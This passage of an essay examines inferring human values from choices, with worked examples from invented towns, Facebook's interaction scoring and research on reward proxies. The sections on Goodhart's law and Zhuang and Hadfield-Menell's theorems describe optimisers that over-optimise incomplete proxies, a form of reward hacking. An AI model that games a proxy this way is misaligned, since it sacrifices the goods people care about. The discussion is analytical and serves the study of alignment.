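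The model makes one prediction that a town could test. If 71 per cent of residents prefer P to Q and 60 per cent prefer Q to a third flat, the odds multiply, so 79 per cent should prefer P to the third flat. If only half do, no set of rewards fits all three results. The program will still return the closest fit, so somebody has to check for a mismatch. The assumption is still in common use. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also treats people's preferences as the product of a hidden "true reward function".

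Learning from comparisons has worked well where people can recognise what they want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. From about an hour of these comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, which would be hard to specify in a formula. The researchers liken the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

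People could also mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a choice for each. If they said they couldn't compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out of the data. This probably does no harm with backflips, but with flats it would delete the mother's answer about P and Q, which is evidence that two options may have no order. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the same model to self-driving cars, using annotators' judgments of which of two drives was more ethically appropriate. People are probably most likely to say they can't compare two options when the choice is about ethics.

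### What the choices leave open

Two reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well, however much of it a program observes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward function would go undetected for several kinds of data.

A person who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about her preferences than one who never does. A resident who never wavered would choose flat P over flat Q every time, however small the gap in value between them, so her choices would show only the order of her preferences. If she wavers more when the flats are close in value, the proportion of times she picks P shows how large the gap is. With unlimited choices like these, covering both single steps and longer sequences, a program could recover the whole reward function, except its values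 for events that can't happen.

Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact pattern of the mistakes. It also assumes that the program has an accurate measure of how error-prone people are. Suppose residents of Town B choose Q over P 86 per cent of the time, while residents of Town A choose P only 71 per cent of the time. Town B's residents may care twice as much about the difference, or they may simply have looked at the flats more carefully, and the choices fit both explanations.

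Choices between gambles avoid this problem because they can show how much better one flat is than another even if the mother makes no mistakes. Suppose she is indifferent between getting flat Q for certain and taking a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of her favourite flat on the list and a 30 per cent chance of the worst one. If we give the worst flat 0 and her favourite 1, Q gets 0.7. If all her choices between gambles follow the standard axioms of rational choice, they fix an interval scale. But she may dislike gambling with her home, and her choices would then reflect both her opinion of the flats and her attitude to risk.

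A program can also learn by watching people act, but what it learns may not carry over to a new place. Suppose it studies housing officials who move families back to their old neighbourhoods, in a town where half of these families resume their old friendships. From the officials' decisions, the program can learn only how good such a move is on average. An average of 5 could come from a reward of 10 when the friendships resume and 0 when they don't, or from 4 when they resume and 6 when they don't. In that town the difference doesn't matter. In another town, where nine out of ten families resume their friendships, the move is worth 9 under the first pair of rewards and 4.2 under the second. If the best alternative there is worth 6, the program will move the family only if it has learned the first pair.

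Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a reward depends on an action's consequences, and actions have different consequences in a new setting, then data on how people acted in the old setting may barely constrain the rewards in the new one. They also point out that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision, as in Town A. A weight learned from Town A's decisions may therefore work well there but be useless for decisions in Town B.

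### The opposite values fit too

All these results assume that people mostly choose what is better by their own judgment. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It treats a person's actions, which are all an observer sees, as the result of a reward function and a "planner". The planner turns the reward function into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes.

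Suppose a tenant always picks the flat nearest her friends. She may value friendship and choose well, loathe her friends and choose badly every time, or value nothing and pick that flat out of habit. For any reward function, there is some planner that produces exactly her behaviour. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because each explanation can fit those too. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is just more behaviour.

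Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the first explanation isn't the simplest, though most people would say it is. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and find that the tenant who chooses well and the tenant who wants the opposite and always gets it wrong need programs of about the same length. The simplest explanations are useless ones, such as that she wants to do whatever she does. A realistic account, in which she values her friends but puts off filling in forms, needs a longer program. The argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has managed to define "reasonable", but the result doesn't seem to be specific to one language.

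When developers of housing software assume that people choose roughly what they want, they prevent it from inferring that tenants hate their friends. Less obvious mistakes are the practical danger. If a tenant never applies for a safer flat because the online form baffles her, a program designed to allow only for random errors will infer that she cares little about security. Someone has to specify that the form is a barrier. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, and compare the problem to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share many of these assumptions, but they didn't get them from choices alone.

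### Reading a value off a braking threshold

We can use the same kind of inference to work out the values built into a machine from its behaviour. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, considers a machine that must choose between two actions, such as a car that either brakes or drives on. The car might stop needlessly or fail to brake for a pedestrian, and its designers must have treated one mistake as worse than the other, even if they never wrote down by how much.

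The calculation is easiest if the car's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when it puts the chance of a pedestrian at 1 per cent, there really is one in 1 per cent of cases. Let p be the chance at which it starts to brake. Just at that point, braking and driving on should have the same expected loss:

p × loss from a missed pedestrian = (1 − p) × loss from a needless stop

If the car brakes once the chance of a pedestrian reaches 1 per cent, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99 times as bad as a needless stop. At a threshold of 0.1 per cent the ratio would be 999, and at 50 per cent the two mistakes would count the same.

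A passenger can't usually see the car's probabilities, so Bontempi uses its error rates instead. Suppose that a car meets a million scenes, and a thousand of them contain a pedestrian. A slightly lower threshold would catch one percentage point more of the pedestrians, which is 10 people, and raise the rate of needless stops by 0.1 points, which is 999 stops. If the designers chose the threshold that minimises the average loss, these two changes must balance at the margin, so a missed pedestrian counts as about 100 needless stops. In general,

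loss ratio = (scenes without a pedestrian ÷ scenes with one) ÷ (rise in detection rate ÷ rise in false-alarm rate)

The "loss ratio" is the loss from a missed pedestrian divided by the loss from a needless stop. In simulations with 20 artificial decision-makers, the method's estimates came close to the ratios Bontempi had built into them. But each decision-maker had a threshold chosen to minimise this kind of loss, so the simulations didn't test how well the method works when thresholds are chosen in other ways.

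It could easily be false in a real car. Engineers may have forgotten to change a default threshold of 50 per cent, which would imply that they thought a dead pedestrian no worse than a needless stop. If the car estimates the chance at 1 per cent when it is really 5 per cent, its behaviour fits a ratio of 19, not the 99 its designers intended. A needless stop can also cause a rear-end crash, in which case the ratio compares two dangers rather than a danger and a delay.

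Bontempi extends the idea to continuous choices such as speed. If driving slightly faster raises the risk of an accident by one in a million and cuts the risk of arriving late by one in a thousand, a car that holds its speed treats an accident as 1,000 times as bad as being late. For a whole journey, the ratio should be the total cut in the risk of lateness divided by the total rise in the risk of an accident. The paper's formula adds up the ratios for each step, so for a journey of four equal steps it gives 4,000 instead of 1,000.

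These are real exchange rates. A car that uses the same threshold every time applies one rate consistently, so its rate is better founded than any inferred from a housing office's choice of a single flat. But the car's rate is weak evidence of a person's values. Bontempi argues that a driver in Naples who accepts a car trained on empty desert roads in Arizona implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than its designers did, but the driver probably doesn't know where the car was trained. It would be more useful to tell her the ratio of 99 before she accepts the car, because she can't object to a threshold she can't see.

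### One reward for two towns

Suppose a company trains a single housing program on the choices of 60 residents of Town A and 40 of Town B, without recording who lives where. The residents compare flats P and Q with a third flat, R, which is very secure but far from everyone they know (friendship 2, security 8, justice 5). Each resident chooses according to their own town's weights.

| | Flat P | Flat Q | Flat R |
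|---|---|---|---|
| Score with Town A's weights | 6.2 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Score with Town B's weights | 5.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Average share of choices won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Flat P beats each of the others with 60 per cent of the choices. Q gets only 40 per cent against P, but everybody prefers it to R, so it averages 70 per cent. The program gives Q the highest reward, although most residents prefer P. Without R in the survey, the program would have put P first.

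Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when the data leave out something that affects people's choices, which they call hidden context. They prove that if people compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their average share of choices. This gives the same ranking as the Borda count, an old voting rule that gives candidates points for their places on each ballot. The Borda count fails one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, which is that a rule must rank two options only by how people rank those two.

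The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If Town A's residents falsely claimed to prefer R to Q, Q's average would fall to 40 per cent and R's would rise to 50. Flat P, their true first choice, would win with 60 per cent.

The method counts people and ignores how much is at stake for each. In an invented example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company asks users of its college-admissions chatbot whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Most of the users are well off and would slightly prefer to read something else. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, and poorer students miss information they need to afford college. A better algorithm can't always fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons don't always reveal which option is best on average, because a choice doesn't show how strongly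 somebody feels. They add that this limit can also be a protection, since a system that gave full weight to strong feelings could serve fanatics.

Missing information can be harmless if people's circumstances add the same kind of random variation to every option, because the program still gets the average order right. Towns A and B don't meet that condition, because living in Town B makes people value some flats more and others less. The pooled rewards are therefore not community-specific weights for either town, and they would change if the company surveyed ten more people in Town B or added another flat. Conditional weights are lost in the same way when nobody records which families are under threat.

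Recording the town would solve the first problem, but a company can't record everything that matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of rewards for each option instead of one number, so that developers can take a wide range as a warning that people may be judging by different standards. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers, some made for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in rewards for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two. A town could use a warning like this to find out which flats its residents disagree about, and then ask them why.

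### Exchange rates in language models

Researchers have also put such choices to language models. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. They fitted a number to each outcome with a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model. To get exchange rates, they then fitted a curve for each country,

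value = a·ln(number of lives) + b

and worked out how many lives in one country had the same value as one life in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o, by this method, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues also reported that larger models' choices were more coherent, and concluded that the models have value systems of their own.

The logarithm makes these rates very sensitive, as it did when Powdthavee priced friendship. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^(gap/a), where the gap is the difference between their b values. With a gap of 0.5 and a = 1, one life in the favoured country counts as much as 1.6 in the other. If the model's choices depend less on how many people are at stake, so that a is 0.2, the same gap gives a rate of about 12. A high rate can therefore come from low sensitivity to the number of people as well as from a strong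 preference between countries.

The answers also depend on how researchers ask. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), tested whether language models hold stable cultural values, and found that the results varied greatly with the format of the questions. A model's agreement with one culture on some issues didn't predict its agreement on others. When they revisited the choices between lives in different countries, much of GPT-4o's apparent favouritism went away once it could choose not to favour either side, an option the Moral Machine hadn't given people.

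In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) object to the larger claim about value systems. They argue that developers train these models with methods from rational choice theory, so the models' choices should be expected to fit that theory. This may explain why the choices are coherent, but not why they would favour one country over another. If a rate of ten to one stayed the same when the question was reworded, it would be worrying in a system that helps to allocate aid, whether or not we call it a value. On the evidence so far, the rate seems to describe only a model's answers to one form of question.

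### How alignment researchers treat values

Smart and colleagues studied what AI alignment researchers think values are. They began with four influential papers, collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and read 94 papers closely. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, but 90 per cent treated them as measurable. 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91 per cent didn't identify whose values they were about.

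The readers didn't always agree on how to classify a paper. Smart and colleagues give an overall agreement of about 85 per cent, but the 15 questions in their own table average about 70 per cent. For two of the main findings, the figures are:

| Question | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper treat values as measurable? | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Does the paper define value? | 75.1% | 0.22 |

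Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 when readers agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they agree perfectly. Two readers who each answered "no definition" at random for 79 per cent of papers would still agree 67 per cent of the time. The finding that most papers don't define values is probably right, but the figure of 79 per cent is uncertain.

The figure for measurability is more reliable as a count, but it may overstate what the researchers believed. The readers were supposed to call values "measurable" if, according to a paper, data could capture them with negligible loss of precision. A researcher can train a chatbot on ratings without believing that, just as a teacher can mark essays without believing the marks capture everything about them. All four starting papers are also closely tied to training systems on human feedback, which helps explain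 why most papers citing them relied on preferences.

### Are preferences values?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest argument against this habit. According to Smart and colleagues, it identifies three assumptions behind the habit: that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that fitting AI systems to preference data makes them safe.

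They object to the first because a preference leaves out the reasons for it. Suppose two tenants both choose flat P over flat Q. One wants to be near her friends, and the other wants to avoid the immigrants who live near Q. The program records the same choice twice. If the first tenant's friends move away, she will no longer want P, but the program could not work that out from the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values may have no common unit, and that a rational person need not rank every option on a single scale. If they are right, the mother's hesitation between P and Q would be reasonable.

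The second tenant raises another difficulty. The standard theory of rational choice requires preferences to be consistent but not acceptable, so it allows a consistent prejudice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align a system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A housing office already works like this to some extent. Its officers may consider a tenant's friends, but not her dislike of foreigners, however sincere.

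LaCroix and Luccioni's objection to ethics benchmarks applies to learned preferences too, since matching people's judgments doesn't show that the judgments are sound. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, also warns that if people begin to defer to a system that predicts their judgments, those judgments will move towards its predictions, and its accuracy will rise even though the system hasn't improved. Town A could see this happen if residents got used to the program's choices and began to give the same answers in its surveys. A test can still show that a program contradicts itself or ignores a reported threat, so Prewitt goes too far in concluding that tests of machine judgment can't tell us anything worth taking seriously.

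The best defence of learning from preferences treats them as evidence about values, not as the values themselves. People often recognise a good option when they can't define what makes it good. Christiano and colleagues found that in some tasks people could compare two clips more easily than they could score either one. Learning from choices also has a political advantage, because it lets the tenant decide what matters, rather than an expert with a theory of friendship. The alternative, in which people negotiate the standards for a housing program, depends on preferences as well, because people have to say which standards they prefer, and some of them will be prejudiced about that too.

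This defence is persuasive, but it means a program can't get its weights from choices alone. Choices can be misleading evidence, because they don't show which of them were mistakes, prejudices or the result of a confusing form. So a town that learns its weights this way has to ask residents for their reasons as well as their choices, and decide openly which reasons it won't count.

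## What happens when a system maximises the numbers?

Suppose Town A measures a family's friendship level by counting the friends it has within walking distance, which anyone can check. After a few years, the town finds that families with higher counts are less lonely, so the count is a good description. The town then pays its housing officers a bonus for raising the average count. An officer can move families nearer to their friends, which is slow, or ask them to think of a few more names for the form, which takes five minutes. A year later, the average has doubled, but residents are as lonely as before, and the town can no longer use the count to find out who is lonely.

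The economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, observing that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the blunter version that most people know as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's version is more accurate, because the collapse is a tendency and some measures survive. Town A learned how the count relates to loneliness while nobody was trying to raise the count, so its evidence doesn't cover what happens when somebody tries.

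In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways the link can fail, all of which could happen in Town A. If a program picks the highest count among several hundred flats, the winner's lead is probably due in part to an error, such as a friend listed twice. The link may also not hold at the extremes, since going from one friend to five may help a family a lot, while going from 40 to 44 may not help at all. The count may not be what prevents loneliness. If healthy people both make more friends and feel less lonely, moving a sick man to a street full of acquaintances may not help him. Finally, people who gain from a high count can fake it. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* opens with an example from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials offered a reward for every dead rat and some residents began to breed rats.

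### Facebook's points for friendship

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank the posts in its users' News Feeds by a new score for "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he wanted to strengthen bonds between people and improve their wellbeing, and he expected them to spend less time on the site. Facebook also had a commercial motive, according to internal documents that reached the press in 2021. Users were commenting, liking and resharing less. Staff built the first version of the score in just over a month, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

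| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 or 30 (reports differ) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Metz reports 15 points for an RSVP, while *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports 30. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five tokens (roughly, words), so a five-word insult scored the same as a five-word message of condolence.

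Suppose a woman announces the birth of her son, and her friends respond with 40 likes and two long comments. At full value that comes to 40 + 2 × 30 = 100 points. A newspaper's post about race gets 20 long comments in which strangers insult each other, which comes to 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180. The discount for strangers is steep, but the quarrel still wins. (The software actually ranked posts by the interactions it predicted, so a post could rise before anybody had commented.)

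These points are exchange rates, so one long comment makes up for 30 lost likes. Facebook had some evidence for them. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and found that who was interacting mattered more than what they did. It also analysed experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post. That measures what keeps people posting, which isn't the same as friendship. Many users told the company they put little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with enough added text earned the full 30 points. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the surveys seemed quite limited, since the documents mention no questions about the content of posts or comments.

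### What the researchers found, and what Facebook changed

The change succeeded by Facebook's commercial measures. The fall in comments slowed, and the number of people using the site each day mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz, citing an internal note from 2019, reports that people spent more time looking at their feeds. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than those from distant acquaintances, so the adjustment for closeness had a sound basis.

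Other findings were much worse. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had a financial interest, but a Facebook researcher then found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other publishers and domains. Data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. A Polish political party told the company that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 per cent.

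Much of this evidence only weakly supports a causal link. The party was estimating its own behaviour and had a reason to blame Facebook, and angry posts attracted comments long before 2018. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that a ranking change wasn't the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is surely true, but the researchers claimed only that the score rewarded anger and that publishers had noticed.

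Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace how Facebook revised the points for reactions:

| Date | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook's researchers found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. An angry reaction also didn't mean that a user wanted more such posts. Zuckerberg had publicly encouraged people to use it to signal dislike, yet each click made similar posts more likely to appear. After Facebook cut the reaction's weight to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence and were as active as before. Facebook changed several other weights in the same revision, so those changes may account for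 some of the improvement.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that the headline about anger is misleading, because Facebook gave all five new reactions the same extra weight. The numbers partly support this. In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, so at five points each, love would have added about 25 times as many points. But the problem was that angry clicks were concentrated on particular posts, which site-wide totals don't show.

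Some of the difficulties resemble Town A's. A "haha" on a serious post is an insult in Myanmar, so a single weight for it couldn't suit every country. Facebook demoted posts it thought harmful by halving their scores. An average post scored in the hundreds, but a few scored as much as a billion and stayed at the top even after being halved. When staff had to choose between a weight of 0 and 0.5 for the angry reaction, they asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

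Zuckerberg resisted a bigger change. The software gave extra points to posts it expected to collect comments and shares through a long chain of reshares. Removing this boost for posts on civic and health topics had reduced false content, and in 2020 the team responsible proposed removing it more widely. According to the team leader's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction score. He was judging a repair to the score by its effect on the score, which was supposed to serve people's relationships.

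Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, replied that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company employed a team to track down and reduce the problems. A spokeswoman added that Facebook had tested several versions before the launch and continually updated the formula. Both treated the trouble as a series of faults to fix one by one. If the trouble comes from maximising an incomplete score, fixing individual weights won't be enough.

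### Why the goods left out fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this possibility in a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the model, people care about several goods, and more of each is better. Each good has a lowest possible level, and resources are limited, so more of one good eventually means less of another. A machine maximises a proxy, a score that stands in for what people want. The proxy rises with some of the goods and leaves out the others.

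The paper's first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every good omitted from its score is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a good that counts towards its score, so it would not yet have settled. The machine would do this even without hostility to the omitted good, because the resources have another use. Leaving out friendship meant that Town A's program ignored it when comparing two flats, but a program that could also redesign the flats would remove friendship wherever doing so freed resources for a good that counts.

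One of their examples is a feed that affects advertising revenue, the quality of interactions, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. True value is the sum of the four levels, and the squares of the levels can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and quality into the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. With an invented starting point and a minimum of zero for each good, the results are:

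| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers would see their proxy rise throughout, but true value would rise with it only in the first half. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports the same pattern outside the model, citing experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of a learned reward first improved a system's performance, as measured by a better standard, and then reduced it.

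In this example the loss stops at 14.1 because no good can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which the loss can be as large as we like. For every level of true value, the set of states that are within the resource limit and at least that good must be compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either over the limit or not good enough. If the condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy will bring true value below any given level, provided the minimum for an omitted good is low enough. The condition holds, for example, if each extra unit of a good adds less value, or takes more resources, the more of that good there already is, given a few technical assumptions.

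Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three remedies work in the model:

- The machine holds every omitted good at its current level. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true value.
- People keep changing the proxy so that it contains the goods for which a little more resource currently does the most good. At the start of the example, another point of revenue uses up about half as much of the budget as another point of diversity, so revenue belongs in the proxy. Once all four levels reach 5, that reason has gone and people should stop the machine. This works only if the machine moves slowly and never wastes resources. Without the second assumption, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once.
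- People combine the two methods. At each step the machine trades only between the good where resources do most and the good where they do least, and leaves the rest alone. This leads to the best possible state.

Neth objects that these remedies require someone to measure wellbeing, either to hold it constant or to work out when it has become the most urgent good, and people use proxies largely because such goods are so hard to measure. He prefers the more modest policy of stopping when things are getting worse overall, which requires knowing only whether things are improving or getting worse. Facebook had that information from its user surveys in 2018 but did not stop.

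Neth also shows that the second theorem is less alarming than it sounds. If the feed had started with a level of 2 for everything, true value would have risen from 8 to 14.1, so maximising the incomplete proxy would have been much better than doing nothing. The theorem's condition also excludes any measure of value that has a limit on how bad things can get, although incomplete proxies can clearly do harm in that case too. He proposes a simpler condition, that some omitted good is above its minimum today and every possible state with that good at its minimum is worse than today. If this holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave us worse off. The feed in the table meets this condition, because it started with a true value of 18 and can't exceed 17.3 without any wellbeing. His condition needs only a ranking of states, so it applies even if the critics are right that the goods have no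 amounts.

### Including every good at the wrong rate

Including every good in the proxy doesn't remove the danger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that rise with every good people care about but get the exchange rates between them wrong. It proves that for any state where no good can rise without another falling, some proxy of this kind leads a strong enough optimiser there. In the feed example, one such state has 10 points of revenue and nothing else. Its true value is 10, which is lower than the 14.1 reached when the proxy leaves out two goods altogether.

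How much value is lost to a wrong rate depends on how wrong it is and on how the goods compete. If the feed's designers weight revenue twice as heavily as they should and the other three goods correctly, true value ends at 18.9 out of a possible 20. If they weight it ten times too heavily, true value falls to about 12.8. So rough weights can be quite safe when, as here, each good gets harder to raise as its level rises. Where goods trade off at a constant rate, a system maximising a weighted sum puts everything into whichever good currently seems to add the most to that sum, and a small error in the weights can move the system from one extreme to another.

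A related mistake is to reward a means to an end as if it were the end itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even slightly confusing the two can do severe damage. Suppose a system earns 1,000 points for helping two people become friends, which takes 100 steps, and 50 points for prompting a comment, which takes one. It averages 10 points a step from friendships and 50 from comments, so it keeps prompting comments.

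Cross and colleagues also consider a proxy that agrees with people about almost every outcome. A machine controls two railway switches, which allow four outcomes. It values three of them as people do but wrongly rates the fourth, a crash, highest. It is right about 75 per cent of the outcomes and will always choose the crash. When there are more outcomes, a far smaller share of errors can have the same effect. A housing program might match residents' judgments on 999 flats out of 1,000 but rank the worst flat first. If it chooses from all 1,000, it will give the family the worst flat.

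The theorem proves only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say they haven't shown how likely training is to produce one, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. Agreement on a random sample of flats is weak evidence about the flats the program will choose, so the town should check those separately.

### Ranking feeds to reduce hostility

A number for a social good can also help. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2024), Chenyan Jia and colleagues scored social media posts using a social science measure of anti-democratic attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence. They then showed different rankings of the posts to 1,380 American supporters of the two main parties. People who saw a feed with high-scoring posts moved down were less hostile to the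 other party afterwards, by 0.25 standard deviations, than people who saw a feed ranked by engagement. Removing the posts instead reduced hostility by 0.20 standard deviations. Neither change made the feed less engaging.

An effect of 0.25 is small. It means the average person in the group with the new ranking was less hostile than about 60 per cent of the comparison group. But the effect persisted when the researchers replaced human scoring with a language model, whose scores correlated at 0.75 with the human ones. In a new experiment with 558 people, the effect was again 0.25.

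These participants saw a feed built for the study, but an experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, changed people's real feeds on X. In the weeks before the 2024 American presidential election, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. For ten days it moved these posts down for some participants and up for others. Seeing fewer of them made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in these feelings in the United States.

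Moving posts according to the language model's scores improved something people care about, even though the scores didn't measure democracy and nobody showed that the steps between them were equal. The experiments are convincing partly because the researchers asked participants about their feelings instead of counting a better score as success. That check was missing when Zuckerberg judged repairs by the interaction score. The researchers also moved posts within a feed that still served other purposes, and didn't try to maximise the score.

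However, the study avoided one of Goodhart's problems because the people writing the posts didn't know about the score. If X adopted the score for everyone, campaigners would soon learn which insults the model misses. Ten days is also too short to show whether the warmer feelings last.

### When people adopt the number as their aim

Publishers and politicians on Facebook changed what they did to suit the score, but many of them disliked doing so. Spanish parties told the company that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but that "you use what works". In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, in which people come to want the score itself. He says value capture happens when someone with rich or still unformed values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning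 without being adapted to their own case.

In Nguyen's first example, a relative of his went on a long European holiday with two old friends who wore step counters. The friends refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily goals. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but they had a number only for the steps.

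The same thing can happen to whole institutions. When *US News & World Report* began to rank American law schools, many schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor communities nearby, because those missions lowered their rank. Administrators could do this while privately disliking the ranking, which makes it a case of bad incentives. Many applicants, however, stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education and aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them. Nguyen counts only the applicants as a clear case of value capture. He also cites the Human Development Index, whose makers published it with long warnings that it was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the warnings and became keen to climb the ranking, although a higher rank brought no reward.

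The risk in Town A is that families start to choose flats by the friendship score. A mother might take a flat with six friends nearby over one with two, without asking which of those friends she would call in an emergency.

Nguyen's critics can reply that crisp measures let strangers cooperate and hold each other to account. A thousand towns can't cut carbon emissions together if each has its own subtle idea of what counts as a cut. People can also challenge a written number more easily than an official's private judgment, as with Town A's weights. Facebook's employees could argue about the angry reaction because someone had written down that it was worth five likes. The public couldn't join in until the documents leaked, so a number makes an institution accountable only to those who can see it.

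Nguyen accepts much of this. He thinks the gain from coordination outweighs the loss for carbon emissions but not for our enjoyment of art. He recommends "value federalism", in which some values are set on a large scale and others by small groups or individuals. He also doesn't object to someone who counts steps for a few months, then asks whether she feels better, and stops if she doesn't. The housing office could treat its friendship score the same way, by visiting families a year after they move and asking, without mentioning the score, whether they have anyone to talk to.

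## Can a machine weigh these goods without a single score?

A weighted sum can miss a good option even when every level is accurate and nobody tries to exploit the score. Suppose a family can choose between three flats, which staff have scored only for friendship and security. One is next to all their friends but has no lock (10, 0). Another is very secure but far from everyone they know (0, 10). The last is middling on both (4, 4). Many families would take the middling flat, because each of the others lacks something they can hardly do without, but no weights will make the program choose it.

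The proof takes two lines. Let the weights be a and b, with neither below zero and at least one above it.

- The lopsided flats score 10a and 10b. These average 5(a + b), so at least one of the two scores 5(a + b) or more.
- The middling flat scores 4a + 4b = 4(a + b), which is less.

On a graph with friendship on one axis and security on the other, all points with the same score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The program in effect slides this line outwards and picks the last flat it touches. The middling flat lies behind the line joining the two lopsided flats, which runs through (5, 5). Whatever the weights, the sliding line therefore passes the middling flat before it reaches at least one of the lopsided flats. A flat at (6, 6) would lie in front of the joining line, and equal weights would choose it. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic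 Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit for any number of goals: fixed weights can find options where the frontier of best trade-offs bulges outwards, but not where it has a dent.

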